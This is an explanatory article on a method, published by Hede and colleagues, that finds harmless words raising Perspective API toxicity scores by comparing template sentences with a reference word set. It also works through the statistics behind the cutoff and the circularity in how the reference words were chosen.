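# Finding words that raise toxicity scores above a neutral reference set

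## Toxicity scores and why harmless words can raise them

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely people are to find a text rude or abusive, normally as a number between 0 and 1. Newspapers use these scores to sort reader comments, and researchers use them to measure hostility in collections of posts too large to read. However, some harmless words raise the scores. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) proposed a systematic way to find such words by putting each candidate word into the same few neutral sentences, scoring the results, and comparing them with the scores of a reference set of ordinary words.

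### What Perspective API takes in and returns

Hede and colleagues tested Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A website or a researcher's program sends it a text and gets scores back. Jigsaw released it in February 2017, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). It became the field's standard tool, and *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw will switch it off on 31 December 2026.

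Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely "to make someone ...". This definition depends on how a reader would probably react, not on a list of forbidden words or the writer's intention. *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides by Jigsaw engineer Lucy Vasserman, gives the example "Shut up. You're an idiot!", which gets a toxicity score of 0.9. Jigsaw's service also scores attributes such as insult (0.4 for this example) and threat (0.1), but most research uses only the toxicity score.

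The model scores a comment using only its text. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reports that Jigsaw had at least ten paid crowd workers rate each training comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. A neural network then learned to predict the ratings. The paper describes the finished model as applying a kind of statistical if-then, in which certain words or combinations of words add to the score.

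To turn a score into a label, the user picks a decision threshold and counts everything at or above it as toxic. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) reports that research papers generally set the threshold between 0.5 and 0.7. Hede and colleagues used 0.5. According to Jigsaw, in VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, most of its users, who are largely moderators, set it at 0.7 to 0.9. Nearly all ordinary text scores in the low range, below the threshold. *Toxic Bias* found a median score of about 0.023 in a random sample of tweets from eight European countries outside the German-speaking area.

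### What the number does not measure

Jigsaw rescales its toxicity scores, so a score of 0.2 does not mean that a fifth of readers would object to the text. Hartmann and colleagues report from Jigsaw's release notes that the company normalises the scores against a set of texts of which half are toxic, a mix found in no real comment section. The training labels do roughly represent a share of readers. According to Apollo's *Google*, a page that reproduces Jigsaw's documentation for users of another moderation tool, a comment that 6 of 10 raters tagged as toxic gets the label 0.6. Jigsaw encouraged people to read the scores the same way. A passage of its documentation that a user quoted on GitHub explains a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" as meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic.

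The even split strongly affects what a score means. Suppose the scores are exactly right on the balanced set, so that one in five texts scoring 0.2 is toxic, which is four harmless texts for each toxic one. On a forum where a tenth of the comments are toxic, harmless comments are nine times as common as toxic ones instead of equally common. The same model would then give a score of 0.2 to 36 harmless comments for each toxic one, and the toxic share at that score would drop from 20% to under 3%. By the same calculation, the toxic share at a score of 0.7 would drop from 70% to about 21%.

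Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, measured the gap on real text. They collected 8.93 million tweets directed at candidates in the 2017 British general election and drew 1,000 of them spread evenly over Perspective's score range. Five trained annotators judged each one. When Perspective scored a tweet at about 0.7, the probability that most annotators called it toxic was only about 0.2. The close match with the arithmetic above is partly luck, since toxic tweets were probably much rarer than one in ten in that collection. The 0.2 is uncertain because the annotators disagreed a great deal. One marked 12 of the 1,000 tweets as toxic, and another marked 103. Even so, the probability was well below the score for every annotator.

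The order of the scores was much more reliable than their size. A toxic tweet outscored a non-toxic one about nine times in ten. Vidgen and colleagues conclude that the scores are ordinal, meaning a higher score indicates a higher chance of toxicity, but a score twice as high need not mean twice the chance. A doubled score also doesn't mean the text is twice as bad, because the score estimates how likely a reader is to see any toxicity in it. A mild insult that everybody recognises could therefore outscore a vicious one that half the readers miss.

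### How a harmless word picks up an association with abuse

A classifier learns from examples, so if a word appears mostly in abusive ones, the model is likely to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias in Machine Learning*, a page from the research effort behind Perspective, describes an extreme case in which every training comment that mentions sexuality is a personal attack, so the trained model will probably treat any discussion of sexuality as toxic.

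Jigsaw's researchers found a milder version of this problem in their own models. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that early classifiers gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The training data were 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About a tenth of all comments were toxic (9.6% in the team's test set), so these figures imply that more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and that a model that gave such comments high scores was usually right on its training data.

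| Word | Toxic comments containing it | All comments containing it | Implied toxic share of comments with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | about 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | about 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | about 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | about 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | about 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | about 9% |

The frequencies come from Dixon and colleagues. The last column is the ratio between these frequencies multiplied by 9.6%. It is approximate because the published percentages are heavily rounded.

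A neural network can in principle learn to distinguish "gay" in a slur from "gay" in a self-description, but it needs enough examples of the self-description. When those are scarce, training does not penalise it for scoring the word itself. Toxic comments also tend to be short, and the models were sensitive to length, so a five-word sentence containing "gay" resembled the abusive examples in both wording and length.

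Dixon and colleagues addressed the problem by rebalancing the training data. They listed 51 common identity terms by hand, including "lesbian", "deaf", "elderly" and "Canadian", and looked for the ones that toxic comments used disproportionately. For those terms, they added harmless text until the balance of toxic and non-toxic examples matched that of the whole dataset within each range of comment lengths. The 4,620 added samples came from Wikipedia articles, which the team assumed to be harmless, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5%. They then put the identity terms into template sentences, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and counted how often the model called a harmless sentence toxic for each term. The summed gaps between the terms' false-alarm rates and the overall rate shrank by 29%. In a control model, for which the team added 4,620 random Wikipedia samples instead,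 the gaps grew by about 5%, so the improvement came from the choice of text rather than the amount. The rebalanced model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones about as well as before.

How far this carries over to real comments is less clear. Vasserman's slides compare the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model. They report an improvement on template sentences but mixed results on real comments, with some bias left in the short ones.

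### Wrong labels and raised scores

The same slides give the scores of three harmless sentences from what Vasserman calls a naively trained model. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" scored 0.52, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" scored 0.46. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the first two are wrongly labelled toxic. The third is correctly labelled non-toxic, but 0.46 is a strangely high score for a sentence that could be a dictionary definition. Raising the threshold to 0.7 also corrects the label of the sentence about being transgender, although its score stays the same.

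A harmless word can push a text's score over the threshold, which produces a wrong label, or it can raise the score within the low range and leave the label correct. Hede and colleagues call the second case a sub-error.

The usual kind of test counts wrong labels, so it misses sub-errors. Suppose a classifier gives "The plumber is at the door" a score of 0.05, and the score rises to 0.35 when "priest" replaces "plumber". With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier correctly labels both sentences as not toxic. The test finds no errors for either word, so the classifier appears to treat them alike despite the difference of 0.30. The test would count an error only if the "priest" sentence scored 0.50 or higher.

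Comparing false-alarm rates requires a threshold, but Dixon and colleagues note that many users sort comments by the raw score without setting one. So they added a measure that works without a threshold, though it needs text already labelled as toxic or harmless.

Whether sub-errors matter depends on the use. A moderator who reads only comments scoring above 0.9 can ignore a rise from 0.05 to 0.35. Sub-errors matter to Hede and colleagues because they wanted to characterise the typical incivility of whole television programmes, and most of the data for that are in the low range. They also think a sentence containing several words that cause sub-errors will probably end up over the threshold.

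### Words that nobody suspects

Somebody had to think of each of the 51 terms on Dixon and colleagues' list. Identity words were a sensible place to start, since abusive comments often attack groups of people. But a word that nobody suspects never goes into a template, so it gets no score and no balancing text. Rieder and Skop point out that the remedy works well for the selected terms within the framework that measures them, which leaves open how people select the terms. Conversation AI similarly concedes that failing to find bias around a topic does not show that none exists.

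The training-data explanation applies to any word that appears more often in abusive comments than in other comments, whether or not it names a group, so some words with raised scores may be surprising. People who insult each other online say "you" a lot, for instance. Hede and colleagues found raised scores for "you", and also for "she", "baby" and "toddler". Probably no one would think to put "toddler" on a list of suspect words. Dixon and colleagues themselves hoped that later work would do away with the hand-made list.

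The alternative is to test ordinary vocabulary in bulk, as Hede and colleagues did with 2,671 words from news programmes. It is then hard to decide which results to report. The threshold identifies wrong labels, but there is no similar cutoff among low scores. If a word in a neutral sentence scores 0.13, for example, the number alone doesn't show whether that is high. Nogara and colleagues, who stress that the score has no meaning in absolute terms, found a median of 0.132 for German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and 0.012 for machine translations of those tweets into English. A score of 0.13 is thus unremarkable for the German tweets but more than ten times the median for the English versions, although their content is much the same. The template may also affect the score, if a question or a negation scores higher than a plain statement whatever word fills the slot. A word's score can therefore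 be called high only in comparison with a stated reference.

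## The reference-set method step by step, and the words it found

Hede and colleagues took both their test words and their reference words from transcripts of three American news programmes: PBS NewsHour on public television, The Rachel Maddow Show on left-leaning MSNBC, and Hannity on right-leaning Fox News. The 51 transcripts were from February 2019 and covered 17 days on which all three programmes aired.

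Ideally the researchers would have tested every word in the transcripts, but they thought this might be impractical for a large vocabulary. Instead, they sampled the thousand words from each programme that contributed most to its average score compared with another programme's. Some words were chosen for more than one programme, so the sample contained 2,671 distinct words. Different spellings counted as different words, so "black" and "Black" are separate entries. The sample also includes transcript notation such as "CROSSTALK".

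The sample contains only words that seemed to affect a programme's score. It is therefore not representative of English, or even of television speech, and the method probably flagged a larger share of these words than it would of words drawn at random.

### Five sentences that fit any word

Next, Hede and colleagues put every word into the same sentence templates. Templates from earlier studies were unsuitable because they were written for identity words. For example, "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", from Dixon and colleagues, works with "gay" or "tall" but not with "sleet" or "yourself". Hede and colleagues wrote five new templates that refer to the word itself instead of using it, so any word fits.

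| Template | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| We wrote WORD on the page. | Neutral statement |
| They whispered WORD to themselves. | Neutral statement |
| I erased the word WORD from the page. | "Erased" can sound negative, but its sense here is neutral |
| You didn't write WORD. | Contains a negation |
| Did he say WORD? | Is a question |

The last three add variety, in case a word affects the score differently in a denial or a question than in a plain statement.

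Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "You're an idiot" uses an insult, while "Did he say idiot?" only mentions one. All five templates mention the word, so none of them should sound rude, whatever word fills the slot. If a template scores unusually high, the word is probably the cause. If the score reaches the decision threshold, the resulting "toxic" label is wrong, even when the word is a slur.

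However, classifiers struggle to distinguish mentioning a word from using it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested Perspective on replies to hate speech, which often repeat a hateful claim to reject it. Based on its toxicity scores, Perspective wrongly labelled 20% of these replies as hateful and missed 37% of the statements that really were hateful. A word's template score therefore reflects both how strongly the classifier associates the word with abuse and how well it recognises that the word is only being mentioned. Recognising a mention hardly matters for "toddler", but it could matter a lot for an insult. It also matters for news, where a journalist can report a rude remark without being rude.

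People also rarely talk like this. "They whispered you to themselves" is a strange sentence, and if "you" raises the score there, it may not do so in "See you tomorrow". Hede and colleagues call their choice of templates ad hoc, like the choices in earlier work, and such choices can affect the results. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded five of the older identity templates in 43 ways that roughly kept their meaning, and ran them through a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. The summed gaps between identity terms shrank by 25% for false-alarm rates but grew by 127% for the rates of missed toxic sentences. Hede and colleagues would probably have got somewhat different word lists from five other templates.

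Perspective scored 13,355 sentences, one for each combination of the 2,671 words and five templates. For each word, the team used the average of its five scores, called the template score, and the highest of the five. The average shows whether the word tends to raise scores, and the highest shows whether it causes a wrong label in any template. The highest score also depends on the number of templates, since each extra sentence is another chance to reach 0.5. Repeating the method with fifty templates would likely produce more error triggers, even if nothing else changed.

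### Setting aside offensive words and choosing ordinary ones

Some of the 2,671 words deserve a high score in most contexts. To separate them from the rest, two of the authors independently classified every word as offensive or not, then discussed their disagreements. They did this without looking at the template scores. Seeing the scores might have led them to call a word offensive because Perspective rated it highly, and the method would then have missed the mistakes it was meant to find. They classified 65 words as offensive and the other 2,606 as not offensive.

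The line between the two groups is debatable. "Mad", "insane", "hoax" and "cheater" count as offensive, while "sick", "lying", "heartless" and "treasonous" count as non-offensive, even though people use some of these as insults.

The reference set consists of 742 words from the same list. All were fairly common, appearing in at least 10 speaker turns (uninterrupted stretches of talk by one person). They also came from turns that Perspective had scored below 0.15, so the baseline depends partly on the classifier being tested. None of the words was on the offensive list. They scored very much alike in the five template sentences, with a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.01.

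A mean of 0.09 is similar to what Perspective gave other simple sentences at around the same time. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) report 0.08 for "I am a person", 0.03 for "I am a tall person" and 0.14 for "I will fight for people". These harmless sentences differ by up to 0.11, about ten times the standard deviation of the reference set, so a baseline from one set of sentences would be misleading for words tested in another. They also report 0.39 for "I am a blind person" and 0.44 for "I am a deaf person". These are large rises, but both sentences would still be correctly labelled non-toxic at a threshold of 0.5.

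Using the same templates for both groups of words also removes most of the templates' own effect on the scores. For example, "You didn't write WORD" contains "you", which turned out to be one of the words that raise scores. But "you" raises the scores of the reference words too, so its effect mostly cancels out when the method compares a tested word with the reference mean.

### The rule and three worked examples

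For a word *w*, let *s*₁(*w*), …, *s*₅(*w*) be the toxicity scores of the five completed templates. The template score is their average:

*T*(*w*) = [*s*₁(*w*) + *s*₂(*w*) + *s*₃(*w*) + *s*₄(*w*) + *s*₅(*w*)] / 5

Let *M*(*w*) be the highest of the five scores, and let *μ* and *σ* be the mean and standard deviation of the template scores in the reference set. The flagging cutoff is

*c* = *μ* + 2*σ* = 0.09 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.11

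A non-offensive word is an error trigger if *M*(*w*) ≥ 0.5, and a sub-error trigger if *M*(*w*) < 0.5 and *T*(*w*) > *c*. Hede and colleagues give the error rule once as "greater than 0.5" and once as "0.5 or greater", which differ only at a score of exactly 0.5.

The whole procedure is short enough to write as six steps:

1. Put each candidate word into the five templates and get a toxicity score for every completed sentence.
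2. Record the average and the highest score for each word.
3. Have two people classify the words as offensive or not without seeing the scores, and set the offensive ones aside.
4. Pick common words from low-scoring text as the reference set, and compute the mean and standard deviation of their template scores.
5. Add two standard deviations to the mean to get the flagging cutoff.
6. Go through the non-offensive words. If the highest score is at least 0.5, report an error trigger. Otherwise, if the average is above the cutoff, report a sub-error trigger.

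Suppose the transcripts contained three invented words, "blick", "dax" and "wug", all of them inoffensive, with these scores:

| Template | blick | dax | wug |
|---|---|---|---|
| We wrote WORD on the page. | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| They whispered WORD to themselves. | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| I erased the word WORD from the page. | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| You didn't write WORD. | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
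| Did he say WORD? | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| **Average** | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| **Highest** | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| **Result** | not flagged | sub-error trigger | error trigger |

"Blick" scores like an ordinary word. "Dax" never scores near 0.5, but its average of 0.12 is above the cutoff. "Wug" scores lower than "blick" in four of the five templates, but it scores just over the 0.5 threshold in the question, and one wrong label is enough for the method to select it.

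The average for "wug" is also above 0.11, as it will be for practically any error trigger. If a word reaches 0.5 in one template, its other four scores would have to average about 0.01, far below what ordinary words get, to bring its overall average down to 0.11. Error triggers are therefore the extreme cases among the words with raised template scores.

Sub-error triggers can have very different scores. A word qualifies if it scores slightly more than 0.02 above the reference mean in every template, or if it matches the reference mean in four templates and scores just over 0.19 in the fifth. A word that scores 0.45 in all five also qualifies. Hede and colleagues list the words without their scores, so a reader can't tell which ones barely passed the cutoff.

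### What the offensive words can and cannot confirm

The 65 offensive words were a useful check because they show how the two rules handle words that people actually find insulting.

| Group | Words | Average template score | Met the error rule | Met the sub-error rule | Met neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 65 | 0.48 | 54% | 35% | 11% |
| Non-offensive | 2,606 | 0.11 | 2% | 12% | 86% |

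The percentages for non-offensive words come from the lengths of the two published lists, which have 50 error triggers and 325 sub-error triggers.

The non-offensive words average 0.11, exactly the flagging cutoff, even though the method flags only 14% of them, because a minority of high scores pulls up the mean. If the unflagged words average 0.09, as the reference words do, the 375 flagged words must average about 0.23. The published means are rounded, so the flagged words' true average could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.29, but even 0.16 is well above the cutoff. Some flagged words may have barely qualified, but the typical one was probably not borderline.

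Hede and colleagues conclude from the offensive words that they were looking in the right score ranges, and the check supports this. Offensive words met one of the two rules 89% of the time, about six times as often as other words, so the rules clearly detect something associated with abuse. But the check does not show that 0.11 is a better cutoff than a higher one such as 0.15, which might have caught nearly as many offensive words and far fewer harmless ones. It also does not explain why any particular harmless word is on the list.

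About seven offensive words met neither rule. A likely reason is that classifiers give low scores to insults they haven't learned. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, found that Perspective gave 0.18 to a sentence containing "presstitutes", an Indian slur for journalists, and 0.71 to the same sentence with "prostitutes in the press" instead. A low template score therefore doesn't prove that a word is harmless.

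Hede and colleagues draw a second, weaker conclusion from the check. Since nearly half of the offensive words stayed below 0.5 in every template, they infer that Perspective must take context into account and is "not simply word-spotting". But many of these words are mild; the paper's examples include "bozo", "crock", "mad" and "hoax". A classifier that ignored context and added a fixed amount for each bad word would also score a mild insult in a bland sentence below 0.5. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require comparing scores for the same word used as an insult and merely mentioned, as in "He is a bozo" and "Did he say bozo?".

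### Error triggers

Hede and colleagues classify 17 of the 50 error triggers as identity words and 23 as words about violence or sex. The other ten are four ambiguous words ("Dick", "dirty", "garbage" and "rats"), two informal words ("dopest" and "farting"), and four that fit no category ("brain", "counter-intelligence", "blackface" and "hypocrisy"). The table shows examples of both kinds of trigger side by side.

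| Kind of word | Error triggers | Sub-error triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | gay, Muslim, Jew, LGBT, women | Black, white, Catholic, Chinese, Venezuelans, woman, men |
| Violence and death | kill, murdered, shooting, beheaded | attack, bomber, gun, died, war |
| Sex and sexual abuse | sex, rape, pornography, sexually | molested, undress |
| Children | none | baby, child, kid, toddler |
| Pronouns | none | you, your, yourself, she, her |
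| Personal names | Dick | Hillary, Obama, Putin, Juanita, Hegel |
| Politics and government | counter-intelligence | president, governor, Republicans, voters |
| Negative judgements | dirty, garbage, hypocrisy | bad, evil, fake, heartless |
| Parts of the body | brain | head, nose, mouth, belly |
| Transcript notation and oddities | none | TRANSCRIPT, CROSSTALK, p.m., sleet |

"Gay" and "Muslim" are the most telling entries, because Jigsaw had already altered Perspective to deal with such words and checked the result with its own identity templates. In different sentences, the old associations still produced wrong labels. Hede and colleagues compare this to attempts to remove gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside many language systems. The bias disappeared on the measure researchers had used to remove it but still showed up on others. Hede and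 colleagues did not run the older templates on the same version of Perspective, so the correction may have worked only in sentences like the ones Jigsaw tested, or it may have been incomplete everywhere.

Several entries under identity are really words for prejudice. They include "anti-Semites", "anti-women" and "homophobic", and the sub-error triggers add "racism", "Islamophobic" and "xenophobic". People who condemn bigotry need these words as much as anyone, so a calm discussion of discrimination is likely to score higher than a calm discussion of the weather. (The weather is not entirely safe either, given "sleet".)

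Hede and colleagues suggest that words about violence and sex raised the scores because toxic comments online often contain threats of sexual violence or death, so the classifier came to associate the whole subject with toxicity. News programmes report killings and accusations of sexual abuse every day without being uncivil. "Dick" has an offensive meaning, but in these transcripts it was always somebody's name.

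The lists reflect Perspective's scores when the team tested it, and those scores have since changed. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) compares older and newer Perspective scores for a collection of text openings that researchers use to test language models. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, while only around 200 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The shift towards non-toxic was marked in texts containing "black", "white" and "sex". "Sex" is one of the 50 error triggers, and the other two are sub-error triggers. These three words might raise toxicity scores less in a later test, but the texts also contained other words, which may account for some of the change.

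### Sub-error triggers

The list of 325 sub-error triggers is harder to summarise, partly because it contains so many everyday words. It also includes different forms of the same word as separate entries, such as "lie", "lied", "lies" and "lying", or "guy", "guys" and "guy's", so it contains well under 325 distinct ideas.

Identity words again make up a sizeable part of the list, but they are milder than the ones that caused errors, and many are nationalities or religions. They include "British", "European", "Pakistan", "Christian", "America" and "Americans". Some refer to groups that people don't usually think of as targets of abuse. "Man" and "men" appear along with "woman", although the plural "women" was worse and caused an error. Even "people" and "person" are above the cutoff. This complicates other kinds of test, since Ghosh and colleagues used "person" as the neutral word in their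 templates and measured how far other words moved the score from there.

Hede and colleagues call the words for children odd but don't explain them. These words may raise toxicity scores because people online call adults babies, children or toddlers to belittle them, or because comments about the abuse of children contain a lot of anger. Both explanations are guesses, and neither accounts for "daughter" or "son" very well.

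Political news vocabulary makes up a second large part of the list. It includes offices ("president", "governor", "chief"), parties ("Democrats", "Republicans"), countries in the headlines ("Iran", "Syria", "Yemen", "Korea") and topics such as "abortion", "slavery", "terrorism" and "epidemic". A programme that reports on American politics can hardly avoid these words. The team found at least one sub-error trigger in 3,968 segments of the three programmes, compared with 448 for error triggers.

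Other entries have no obvious connection with abuse. "TRANSCRIPT", "CROSSTALK", "LAUGHTER" and "inaudible" are transcribers' notes. "COOPER", "MADDOW" and "FRANCIS" look like speaker labels, which transcripts print in capitals. "Hts", "litig", "prog" and "n't" are fragments of words. Nobody speaks these aloud, and a careful user would delete them before scoring. "Sleet", "p.m.", "oxygen", "eggs", "upstate" and "ovations" are ordinary words, and it is hard to see why they would raise a toxicity score. They may have only just passed the cutoff, which was set 0.02 above the reference mean, or they may reflect some accident of the training data.

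### Guesses about pronouns and names

Hede and colleagues offer conjectures to explain why the second-person pronouns, feminine pronouns and personal names are sub-error triggers. The team measured scores but did not examine the data Jigsaw had used to train Perspective.

For "you" and "your", the team suggests that people who write toxic comments often address another participant directly. Data from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, fit this explanation. *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025) found second-person pronouns in 71% of 202 toxic comments and in 36% of 5,316 comments from non-toxic discussions. That ratio of about two to one is much smaller than the six-to-one ratio for "gay" in Jigsaw's Wikipedia data. The difference might explain why "gay" causes wrong labels while "you" only raises scores in the low range, though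 neither ratio comes from the data behind the version of Perspective that the team tested.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) tested a related classifier, Detoxify, on news comments that most human raters had judged non-toxic. Detoxify is freely available and was trained on data from Jigsaw. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of the comments without second-person words and 8.4% of those with four or more. Individual human raters, judged against the majority of the others, showed a smaller rise, from 5.9% to 10.0%. Comments that repeat "you" may therefore be slightly more likely to strike someone as rude, with the classifier exaggerating the effect. But training data may not fully explain the effect, because Yue found a far steeper rise, from 12% to 51%, in Claude Haiku 5.5, a general-purpose language model that answered the raters' question from written instructions.

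The conjecture about "she" and "her" has less support. Hede and colleagues think these pronouns score higher because many toxic comments about third parties are about women. If so, comments that mention women should be toxic more often than comments that mention men. But they are toxic less often in the public dataset of news-site comments that Jigsaw released for a 2019 competition. *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (2021) gives a toxic share of 9.14% for comments that mention women and 9.60% for those that mention men. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) counts comments from the same source differently and gets 13.66% for women and 15.05% for men, compared with 7.99% for all comments.

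By the second count, comments about either sex are toxic more often than average. This could explain raised scores for gendered words in general, and so why "man", "guy" and "males" are on the list, but not why "she" and "her" are there and "he" is not. The paper names only the words it flagged, though, so "he" may have scored normally or may never have been in the sample. These counts are also limited evidence, because a comment can mention a woman without containing "she", and Jigsaw trained Perspective on other comments as well.

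Hede and colleagues argue that a personal name can't be uncivil in itself, so Perspective must have learned a spurious correlation. This is plausible for "Trump", "Hillary", "Obama" and "Putin", which appear often in angry political comments, but less convincing for "Juanita", "Karine" and "Hegel". Those three names might have appeared in a few abusive training comments, or Perspective might give slightly higher scores to some names it has rarely seen.

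## How far the baseline and the cutoff can be trusted

The cutoff of 0.11 is only 0.02 above the mean of the reference set, so a small change in the baseline could add many words to the list or remove many from it. Hede and colleagues did not test this. The calculations that follow use figures from their paper but are not theirs.

Rounding makes the exact cutoff uncertain. A mean reported as 0.09 could be anything from 0.085 to 0.095, and a standard deviation reported as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so the cutoff could be anywhere from 0.095 to 0.125. Sampling error matters much less. With 742 reference words, the standard error of the cutoff is below 0.001 if the scores roughly follow a normal curve. More words of the same sort would therefore give nearly the same result, but it is harder to tell whether they are the right sort of words.

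### What two standard deviations show

Two standard deviations is a common cutoff because only 2.3% of a normal distribution lies further above the mean. If the scores of all 2,606 non-offensive words were normally distributed with the reference set's mean and standard deviation, about 59 words would exceed the cutoff. Their high scores would be real, but would reflect only the ordinary variation between words.

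Classifier scores may not follow a normal curve. *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli* (2010) states Cantelli's inequality, which applies to distributions of any shape. It says that at most 1/(1 + *k*²) of the values can lie *k* or more standard deviations above the mean, which is 20% for *k* = 2. The share reaches 20% only in a very odd distribution, where 80% of the words score exactly 0.085 and the other 20% score exactly 0.11. For distributions with a single peak, *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) gives a limit 4/9 as large, or 8.9%.

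| Shape of the scores | Share above the cutoff | Words out of 2,606 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 2.3% | about 59 |
| Any shape with a single peak | at most 8.9% | at most 231 |
| Any shape at all | at most 20% | at most 521 |
| Actual sub-error triggers | 12.5% | 325 |
| Actual triggers of both kinds | 14.4% | 375 |

The actual counts are far above what a normal curve would give, and above the limit for any distribution with a single peak. They are below the limit for distributions of any shape, so the counts alone do not prove that the tested words differ from the reference words. A difference is still very likely, because it is hard to imagine a distribution odd enough to produce these counts without one.

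The true gap is probably wider than the table shows, because the 2,606 words include the 742 reference words. If the reference scores follow a normal curve, about 17 of those words would exceed the cutoff. The other 358 flagged words would then come from the remaining 1,864, a rate of 19%. However, the team sampled the test words for their contribution to a programme's average score and took the reference words from low-scoring speech, so some difference between the groups was almost guaranteed.

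These figures are weak evidence about any single word. If ordinary variation follows a normal curve, it could account for about 59 of the 375 flagged words, or 16%. It could account for up to 62% of them under the single-peak limit, and all of them under Cantelli's limit. A word at 0.112 may therefore not be unusual, although one at 0.40 surely is.

The rule may also have been looser than it appears, though this is unlikely because researchers normally calculate with unrounded figures. If the team calculated the cutoff from the rounded figures, 0.11 could be just one standard deviation above the exact mean (0.095 + 0.015). A normal curve would put about 413 words above that point, more than the method flagged. Publishing a third decimal place would have settled the question.

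Finally, a cutoff set in standard deviations shows how unusual a score is among the reference words, but not whether the difference is large enough to matter. A rise of 0.02 counts as unusual here only because the reference words have such similar scores. If their standard deviation were 0.03, the cutoff would be 0.15, and a word scoring 0.13 would fall below it.

### Circular selection of the reference words

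In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) warn against circular analysis, which is using the same data both to choose what to compare and to make the comparison. They add that using the data to choose is harmless if the choice is statistically independent of the result when there is no real effect.

The reference set does not meet that condition, because its words came from speaker turns that Perspective had scored below 0.15, and Perspective then scored the same words in the templates. The turns and the templates are different texts, so the method is only partly circular. But a word that raises the score of a speaker turn will probably raise the score of a template too, and the filter tends to keep such words out. This lowers the mean of the reference scores and narrows their spread. If an unfiltered set of common words had a mean of 0.095 and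 a standard deviation of 0.015, for instance, the cutoff would be 0.125 instead of 0.11, and some words now on the list would drop off.

The paper does not make clear how strict the filter was. It says that the reference words "appeared in speaker turns" with low scores, which could mean all of a word's turns or only some of them. If it means all, one turn scoring 0.15 would exclude even a word like "the", and the reference set would consist mostly of moderately common words from calm passages. The circularity would then be serious. It would be slight if a single low-scoring turn was enough, because almost every common word would have qualified, possibly including "president" and "you", which the method later flagged.

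*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) tested such filtering on a similar problem, detecting outliers in six image collections. Each new image was compared with a reference set that contained 1% to 5% outliers, and the target was to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary images. Without filtering, the rate was 0.4% to 0.8%, so the test was stricter than intended and missed outliers. When the researchers removed as many of the highest-scoring reference images as there were true outliers, the rate rose to 1.7% to 3.6%, because they had also removed ordinary images with high scores.

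To fix this, they inspected the 50 highest-scoring reference images by hand and removed only the real outliers, which brought the rate back to about 1%. This is harder with words. A person can see when an image is the wrong kind, but can't tell by looking at "sleet" whether a classifier has learned a false association with it. People can remove fragments and insults from a reference set, but should leave the other high scorers in.

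It is simpler to choose the reference words without the classifier, either by frequency alone or from passages that people have judged civil. Hede and colleagues had such passages because they had asked raters to judge the tone of 219 excerpts from the same programmes.

The method detects only differences between words, so no choice of reference set can reveal an effect that its own words share. If Perspective added 0.03 to the score of every common word, the reference mean would also rise by 0.03, and the method would not detect the increase.

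### Different word lists, different results

Choosing the reference words by hand avoids this circularity, but the list then depends on who makes it. For example, in *MABPD*, Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026) give their media-bias detector a hand-made list of 234 neutral terms, from fields such as medicine, law and economics, that it must not treat as loaded language.

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias in text. In one test, they used word embeddings to measure how closely book reviews of different genres associate women with unpleasant things, repeating the measurement with six published lists of words for women. The lists gave similar results for reviews of romance novels, but differed so much for reviews of history and biography that some showed a large gap between the genres and others showed none. A researcher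 using only one list would have missed this disagreement.

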